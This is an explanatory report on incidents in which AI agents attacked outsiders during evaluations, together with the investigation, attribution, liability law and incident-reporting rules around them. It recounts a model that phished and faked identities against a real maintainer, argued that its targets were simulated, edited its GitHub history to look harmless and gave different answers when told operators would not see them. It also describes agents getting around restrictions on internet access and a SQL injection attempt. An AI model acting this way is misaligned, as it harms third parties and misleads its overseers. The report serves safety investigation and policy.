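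Open internet access made the attacks possible. AISI had deliberately allowed it so that agents could download tools, and no agent had to break out of its test environment. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had internet access and no cyber classifiers. However, five other models completed 44 runs without any unsanctioned action. Internet access explains how Mythos 5 could reach a stranger's project, but not why it did so much more often than the others. The comparison is rough because only some runs had the faulty prompt.

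The classifiers were disabled, but Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's assessment that the safeguards on its public model, Fable 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI also was not monitoring the exercise as it ran, so it found the attack only through general security monitoring.

That leaves the model itself. The best way to study its contribution was to replay the incident with the other conditions held fixed.

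### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the people it was attacking as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, a process called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification. They simulated the tools so that nothing could reach a real person.

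With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. When they asked the model directly about its situation, with about four clarifications in place, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack when it resumed the task.

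Anthropic ran its own replays and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's findings appeared. The table combines the results, using the rates that Bot Mutiny reported for Anthropic's replays.

| Who ran the replay, and from where | What changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, just before the malicious submission | 16 clarifications that the target was real and unrelated | Continued in 25 of 25 |
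| AISI, same point | The same clarifications and an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic, early in the run | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% |
| Anthropic, early in the run | The model's earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Anthropic, during the attack | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Anthropic, during the attack | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

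The two organisations' results during the attack are compatible. AISI saw no stops in 25 replays, which is consistent with a stopping rate of up to about 12%, so it could easily have missed a rate of 5%.

The fall from 83% to 13% is harder to interpret because that replay differed from the others in two ways. Anthropic made the change before the attack began, when the model might have been easier to divert, and edited the model's reasoning rather than the facts it saw. Editing the reasoning shows what the model does once it has recognised the danger, but not whether it would recognise it unaided.

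AISI's results suggest that Mythos 5 often wouldn't. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave many bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was bait, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

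Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never continued. In a wider set of simulated exercises, the same ones AISI had used to test GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none.

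XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why this improvement occurred. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI points out that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. AISI says it can't tell which explanation is right.

When several factors jointly cause an incident, there is no good way to say what percentage of it each one caused. Cutting off the internet would have prevented all of the actions against outsiders. In Anthropic's early replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, so replacing Mythos 5 with one of them would have prevented at least 84% of the attacks that it began. These two figures add up to well over 100% because either change alone would have prevented most of the same attacks.

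### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents that it later used to test its monitors. An outside partner had built the hacking exercises and told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Forkast reports that Anthropic considered the PyPI attack closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it.

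In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now saw two problems in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

Anthropic had also missed a January incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked some runs with internet access, including this one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely with Claude, and found no other case as severe. It has not yet studied the January incident in as much depth as the other three.

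Opus 4.7 made a mistake about permission. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed from the name that the company was part of the exercise. It mostly left the company alone in replays where it was told access was prohibited, so a clear statement of what was off limits would probably have prevented this incident.

Mythos 5 was much harder to correct. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from its run separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on the task.

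Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to uploading a malicious package. When Anthropic made the surroundings look more real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model always abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

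The model's answers to questions were also unreliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7% of cases. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs of unspoken doubt, but found the results inconclusive.

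Reminders worked best when they were recent. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

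The internal research model shows why investigators should replay good behaviour as well as bad. It stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further block of ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same mistaken premise lay behind all its decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

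Letting that model quit made a large difference. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise, leaving it nothing legitimate to attack. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In replays that started when the target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

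### Which remedies follow

| Diagnosis | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment let the agent reach outsiders | A misconfiguration at Anthropic's partner; deliberate internet access at AISI | Isolate the environment, check the isolation and monitor runs live |
| The task had no permitted way to finish | AISI's prohibited network; the research model's missing target | Check that tasks are solvable, and let agents end a broken task |
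| The agent made a mistake about permission | Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when told that access was prohibited | State the limits, and repeat them close to risky actions |
| The model discounted evidence against carrying on | Mythos 5 continued as signs of reality accumulated | Change the training, test for this before release and don't let monitors rely on the model's reasoning |

The operational diagnosis led to quick action. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, a week before the disclosure. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. AISI is building finer network controls and live monitoring, and checking that each task can be solved as intended. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has also committed to run such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls.

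Diagnosing an alignment problem led Anthropic to do more work on the model. Before release, it now tests models on a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which it had never done before. It is also expanding its alignment training and removing training exercises that reward bad behaviour. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning, but Anthropic found no single root cause, so the remedy is less certain than unplugging a cable.

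The second diagnosis doesn't make the first one wrong. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If it had stopped at the first diagnosis, it would have fixed its tests but left customers with a model that behaves recklessly whenever it has a connection and a hard task. As AISI (2026) says, test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, but models also increasingly do long tasks without supervision outside tests.

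### What a target can see

The targets of these attacks start with much less information. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, but gained no access to private data. The events took place during an alignment evaluation and involved Trajectory Labs, an outside company.

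A website's records can show which pages an agent probed and whether it obtained anything private. The agent's instructions and reasoning are in the evaluator's records instead. So a target like Epoch AI can fix weaknesses and warn people about false messages immediately, but it needs the evaluator's help to find out whether anyone told the agents to attack or the agents mistook a real website for part of a test.

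Other targets didn't know they had been targeted until somebody looked. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites after reports of rogue agents elsewhere and found edits by OpenAI's agents, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

Outsiders can sometimes work out what happened from public traces. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a web security service that agents had used to get around restrictions on their internet access. They linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that earlier investigators had attributed to OpenAI, and labelled parts of their evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

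In a second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed hacking attempts on two government sites. *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes one of them. On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. One contained a basic SQL injection, a database command disguised as ordinary input. The data the agents wanted appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests research skills.

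That clue identifies a likely task but not who ran it, because anyone can run a public benchmark. The researchers, from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, said the tactics were consistent with earlier activity attributed to OpenAI, but they did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to the company. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October 2026 post about models from three other developers that tried to get round a website's restrictions during benchmark runs. Another entry, about agents searching old newspapers, is marked "Model and operator unknown".

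On 25 September, Transluce told the Department of Education about the June attempt, 100 days after it happened. A site that deletes its detailed logs after 30 or 90 days would no longer have had them to compare with the researchers' data.

### Agent identifiers and logs

An agent identifier is a label that lets a website connect an action to a particular agent or its operator. It might be an account name, a line of text attached to every web request, or a cryptographic signature. The line of text is easy to copy or leave out, while a signature is very hard to forge without the secret key. Even so, a signature proves only that whoever or whatever held the key made the request.

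MJ Rathbun's GitHub account already served as a partial identifier, since it connected all of the posts and code to one agent, but it didn't show who ran that agent. If GitHub had required a verified operator for the account, Shambaugh could have found out whom to contact. He still would not have known whether that person had ordered the attack.

Identifiers also depend on the agent's cooperation. Mythos 5 signed up to GitHub through Tor under a false identity, and an agent that does this may well drop its identifying label too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used real users' credentials, so the identifiers the company saw were misleading. A website could block every agent without a valid signature, but it would then have to detect agents posing as people.

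Logs contain more information, provided that the operator keeps the right ones. A useful log includes:

- the operator's instructions and every version of the personality file;
- all messages to the agent, including outsiders' text that it read;
- each action, its time and the permissions that allowed it;
- the model version and which safeguards were on.

The agent shouldn't be able to change this record. When people challenged its code, the agent in AISI's worst run edited its earlier GitHub activity to make it look harmless.

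With a complete log, an investigator can often narrow down the origin. If the operator or a user asked for the harm, the action was instructed. If the agent obeyed a request in a web page or a stranger's message, the action was injected. If there was no request at all, the investigator can replay the run several times with a neutral personality file and narrower goals. If the harmful action becomes much less frequent, that would suggest it was configured, while little change would suggest it was unprompted. Somebody could have run this test on MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh if the operator had kept and released such a log.

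Even a complete log doesn't settle what people intended. MJ Rathbun's operator said a typical message was "respond how you want". Someone who wasn't paying attention could have written that, but so could someone who hoped for trouble and wanted to be able to deny it. A log of a model's reasoning doesn't settle what the model intended either, as Anthropic found when it relied on that reasoning in July.

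### When attribution is worth its cost

Independent investigation takes skilled people and access to confidential records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, required three investigators to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents initially lasts eight weeks. AISI published its alignment findings almost three months after it discovered its own incident. iTnews reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

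Setting aside any legal duty to investigate, attribution is worth paying for when:

chance that the answer changes the remedy × harm that the better remedy would prevent > cost of finding out

If a company thinks an investigation has a 30% chance of leading it to a different fix, and that this fix would prevent £200,000 of harm over the next year, it should be willing to spend up to £60,000 on the investigation. If it would isolate the agent and replace the stolen passwords whatever the investigators found, it should do so without waiting for them.

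How useful it is to know who or what started an incident also depends on who is asking. Matplotlib's maintainers would have closed the same pull request if Shambaugh's estimate had been 50% or 95% instead of 75%, so further investigation was of little use to them. A company hosting thousands of agents with similar personality files would have more reason to find out, since it could change the file for everyone. AISI could cut off internet access without knowing what started the incident, but Anthropic needed to know because selected customers were using Mythos 5 outside AISI's tests.

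Mistaken attribution can also do harm. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive. He estimated a one in five chance that the operator had ordered the attack and had no way to check, so publishing the clues could have exposed someone to a mob for an attack they had not ordered.

It is easiest to prepare for attribution before an incident happens. Storing prompts, actions and old personality files costs little and lets investigators replay the incident later. They can start with the replay most likely to change the remedy, and stop once all the remaining explanations lead to the same remedy.

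## Assigning responsibility and meeting reporting duties

A court often has to investigate an incident further than an engineer would, because someone who ordered an attack may deserve different treatment from someone who failed to prevent one, even if the damage and the fix are the same.

Courts hold people responsible under three broad standards. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Depending on the offence, prosecutors may have to prove that the defendant wanted the result, knew it would happen or knowingly took an unjustified risk (recklessness). In negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, whatever the defendant was thinking, and that this caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, defendants have to pay even if they were careful and meant no harm.

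Suppose three operators each run an agent that breaks into a stranger's server and steals customer records. The first operator ordered the break-in. The second gave the agent broad permissions, told it to finish its task whatever it took and never checked on it. The third limited the agent's permissions, told it which systems were off limits and monitored it, but it got in through a flaw that nobody knew about. The details vary between countries, but the likely results are:

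| Operator | Crime that requires intent | Negligence | Strict liability, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the break-in | Guilty | Liable | Liable |
| Configured the agent carelessly | Not guilty, though an offence that covers recklessness might apply | Liable if a careful operator would have foreseen the risk | Liable |
| Did neither | Not guilty | Not liable | Liable |

A prosecutor needs to know whether the agent's operator asked for the attack. Someone suing for negligence needs to know how the operator set up and supervised the agent. Strict liability depends on whose agent caused the damage, regardless of who intended it. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to keeping wild animals and to some unusually dangerous activities, but it is unsettled whether they would apply it to running an agent.

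If an outsider injected the instruction to break in, the outsider is in the same position as the first operator. The person running the agent could still be negligent, for example if they let it read strangers' messages while it held valuable passwords.

A threat model can become evidence of negligence. If a company listed "the agent attacks a stranger's server" and did nothing about it, a claimant can use the entry to show that the company foresaw the harm. Leaving out the entry wouldn't help much, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. More harms become foreseeable as incidents become public. In early February 2026, an operator could fairly say that nobody expected an agent to smear a volunteer who had rejected its code, but that would be a weak excuse now.

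AISI's July incident shows how poorly criminal law fits an agent's unprompted action. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the UK government did not immediately say whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, or whether the people affected were considering legal action. The Act's basic hacking offence requires a person who intended to gain access and knew they had no permission, but AISI says nobody instructed the agent to do what it did. A court hearing a negligence claim could at least consider the open internet access and the lack of live monitoring. But the claim would also require proof of damage, and a maintainer refused the malicious code before it did any known harm.

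### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that people who use AI could escape liability that depends on intention, because today's AI agents don't have intentions in the way that humans do. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose requiring the people who design, maintain and use an AI program to act reasonably, even where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Where the law already demands more of humans, as it does of trustees, they would apply the same standard when those humans use AI, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

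Responsibility always falls on people or companies. They could be liable for what an AI agent does on their behalf, much as employers are for what their employees do. They could also be liable for training or supervising it badly, or for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for others.

Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think the best justification for this standard is that people would otherwise be afraid to say valuable things. An AI program has no liberty to protect and isn't afraid of being sued, so the justification doesn't apply to it. If a language model falsely claims that someone committed crimes it invented, they would treat the model as a defectively designed product and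 ask whether its designers had been negligent. The designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter and test the model, and plan for foreseeable misuse.

Origin still matters under this proposal when a human is involved. Ayres and Balkin would treat it as actual malice if someone wrote a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims were true. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check what they publish. In the MJ Rathbun case, a court could ask whether it was reasonable to let an agent publish posts about real people that nobody had read, without having to decide whether the operator wanted the attack.

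The argument about liberty is weaker for operators, who are human, because the risk of a lawsuit can deter them from doing useful things. Ayres and Balkin want to avoid discouraging useful innovation and think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid it. That seems right for an agent that writes about strangers, since reading a draft before publication takes little time. It is less clear for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, since checking each one would defeat the purpose of using it.

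In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would go further, proposing factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI agent's own conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and developed strategies that nobody had given them. Their proposal wouldn't make the agent a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an entity's legal status from how courts attribute intent and responsibility, so a human or company could answer for what the agent did.

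This is a serious objection to calling agents merely "risky". Mythos 5 invented supporters for its malicious code and timed their endorsements to look independent, which is much more like fraud than like a faulty brake. A finding of intent could also help a victim when the people behind an agent had taken reasonable care, because a negligence claim would fail. But courts would have to infer an agent's purposes from its behaviour and written reasoning, and Anthropic had to withdraw its own conclusions about what Claude believed. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids the need to infer an agent's purposes and seems better suited to ordinary claims for damages.

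### Blaming the agent and blaming the user

One argument against ignoring the origin of a harmful action is about incentives. If nobody asks who started it, an operator can order an attack and blame the agent, and a developer can release a reckless model and blame the user. The commenter "ag" made the point about operators under Shambaugh's second post, and suspected that people who got caught would learn to ask for something subtler next time.

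Another commenter, Velveteen, tested how easily someone could hide their intent. Velveteen asked ChatGPT for a piece about prejudice against AI without saying it was meant as an attack. The result accused whoever had blocked the submission of "insecurity masquerading as policy". A different commenter fairly objected that this wasn't the same as searching a named person's history for damaging material. But if an operator had made a similar request to MJ Rathbun, even a complete log might not have proved that they wanted to hurt anyone.

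The incentive argument holds only if blaming the agent works as a defence. It works when liability depends on intent and nobody can establish what the operator intended. If operators are liable whatever the action's origin, they gain nothing by blaming the agent. The argument is therefore a strong reason to investigate origin while the law still depends on it, but only a weak objection to making the law depend on it less.

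According to the law firm Baker Botts, California's AB 316 has since 1 January 2026 prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. An operator can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a developer can still blame the user if it has evidence that the user was at fault. The law doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove in criminal cases.

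A more general reply to the incentive argument is that duties can attach to running an agent at all. Several of Shambaugh's readers wanted something like this. One compared agents to children, whose parents pay when they burn down a house, and another thought that whoever deploys an agent should be legally responsible if it misbehaves. A legislature could, for example, require operators to:

- keep a record of the agent's instructions and actions;
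- give websites a way to contact them;
- review posts about named people before publication;
- stop the agent promptly after a credible complaint.

Proving that someone broke one of these rules would be much easier than proving that they wanted an attack. MJ Rathbun's operator acknowledges telling the agent to respond without asking and leaving it running for six days after the attack. Those facts would be enough to show a breach of the last two duties.

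Intent could still affect the penalty. Ayres and Balkin point out that US copyright law already works this way. People can be liable for infringement without intending it, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. A similar rule for agents would let a victim recover some damages without proving intent and reserve the heaviest penalties for people who ordered the harm.

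These duties are of little use if nobody can find the operator. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that for two thousand years the law has given legal personality to entities such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders whom courts could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent can act with no identifiable human in that role. Rajagopalan therefore thinks that enforcement is the real problem and that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it. On this view, requiring a registered responsible person may achieve more than defining intent better.

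### What punishment can deter

Punishment deters people who understand the threat and care about avoiding it. An operator who might go to prison for ordering an attack has a reason not to order it. A model can't go to prison or pay a fine, and threatening it could backfire. In Anthropic's contrived blackmail test, the prospect of being replaced helped lead some models to misbehave.

The law can still influence unprompted actions through the model's operators and developers. Operators who are liable for carelessness have a reason to limit permissions and read drafts, and developers have a reason to train their models better. In the invented example of 60 smears a month, suppose criminal penalties led people to order 40% fewer smears. Suppose also that penalties for carelessness led operators to catch half of the unprompted smears before publication, without affecting the ones people order.

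| Law | Smears left if 50 are instructed and 10 unprompted | Smears left if 10 are instructed and 50 unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes only people who order smears | 40 | 56 |
| Penalises only careless operators | 55 | 35 |
| Does both | 35 | 31 |

If most smears are unprompted, punishing only the people who order them achieves almost nothing. If most are instructed, penalties for carelessness might work better than the table suggests, because someone who ordered a smear would know that a court could penalise them for poor supervision even if nobody could prove the order.

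All of this depends on the chance of getting caught:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × size of the penalty

If one attacker in 50 gets caught and the penalty is £20,000, the expected penalty is £400. Better tracing would make existing penalties more effective. This gives governments a reason to pay for attribution even when it wouldn't change how the victim or the agent's operator fixes the problem. Catching one attacker may also discourage others, a benefit that a company will overlook if it considers only its own costs.

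Since the threat of punishment doesn't work directly on models, developers could try to train them to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents this way because they will be increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. Like other training against recklessness, this would help most with unprompted actions. It might also lead an agent to refuse a criminal order, at least when the operator hasn't disguised it as legal.

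### The same cyberattack under three laws

Laws on advanced AI also differ in whether they distinguish human-directed harm from harm that nobody directed. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which applies to developers of "frontier models", trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

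1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition but adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

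According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition is based on the outcome and doesn't mention whether anyone intended the harm.

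Suppose a cyberattack using a frontier model does $2 billion of damage to property, and that the risk was foreseeable. The only difference is what people did:

| What people did | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the targets and approved each stage | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Ordered the attack, then left the agent to it | Probably covered, because nobody supervised it | Covered |
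| Did not ask for the attack and weren't watching | Covered | Covered |
| Did not ask for the attack, but watched and failed to stop it | Probably covered if the model evaded their control; otherwise unclear | Covered |

Under the two American laws, whether the definition covers an attack depends more on supervision than on origin. It can cover an attack that a person starts and then leaves to the agent, but it probably doesn't if the person supervises closely, even when the damage is identical. The third item on the list doesn't obviously bring the supervised attack within the definition, because a model that follows its user's orders hasn't evaded the user's control. Someone could argue that the model has evaded the developer's control, but if the user tricked the model, it would be more natural to say that the user evaded it.

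The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 would have been a hard case if it had done enough damage. People approved the main stages, but Claude worked for hours between some of them. Neither law defines "meaningful", so a regulator would have to decide whether a few minutes of review counts as meaningful.

The gap is odd because the first item covers weapons that people build with a model's help. California legislators also wrote in the law's opening findings that catastrophic risks could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking. A court might cite this to support a broader reading, but the definition is narrower. Lawmakers could close the gap by removing the oversight wording where it applies to cyberattacks.

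The law covers some model conduct that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human," so applying it doesn't require finding a guilty mind in a model. But it doesn't say what state of mind to imagine in the human, which matters because taking someone's money is theft only if the person means to steal it. Cyberattacks don't raise this problem because the law lists them separately and doesn't require a comparison with a human crime.

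Origin does matter under the European rules when developers assess risks in advance. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists "cyber offence" separately from "loss of control", and describes cyber offence largely in terms of what a model could do for malicious actors. A developer that follows the code has to assess both. The code also lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can create risk, and defines it as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. Like Ayres and Balkin's proposal, this definition applies to an agent's conduct regardless of what the agent intended.

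### What to report, to whom and how fast

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers that signed the code, for their most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
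| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| First report | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use | The same | Dates, harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the response so far and any recommendations to the authorities |

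In both American states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The European deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion requires a report if it is reasonably likely to be right.

California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury. Unlike the others, the last type can apply before anyone gets hurt. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

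Most known incidents fall below these thresholds, so their origin never becomes relevant. The attack on Shambaugh fell far below them. AISI's July incident doesn't seem to qualify either, because it caused no known injury or large loss, and the agents deceived outside developers, not the companies that made the models. Under the European code, it would probably count as a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. When developers that follow the code report a serious incident, they have to include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it.

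None of the first reports requires the developer to know who or what started the incident. That is sensible, since the cause can take much longer to establish than the harm. AISI contained its July incident within an hour but then had more than 212,000 messages to review, according to The Record. In California and New York, however, a developer may need to know how closely people were supervising an attack to decide whether reporting is required. If the developer is unsure, it should report anyway. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one.

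Whether a harmful action originated with a human becomes more important in the follow-up reports required by the European code. A developer has to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final one within 60 days. The final report must analyze root causes, including the inputs that led to the model's harmful output and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A developer that signed the code therefore has to investigate the action's origin even if the answer wouldn't change its remedy. It must also keep the records for at least five years.

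Developers may worry that reporting an incident will be taken as admitting fault. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission says reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice. Under New York's Act, a large developer can still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm, so it can report on time without first settling who was to blame.

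These reporting duties apply to the companies that develop the most capable models. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop has no duty to report under any of them, even if the agent causes a disaster. In California and New York, members of the public can report incidents, so a victim could alert the authorities if the operator does not.
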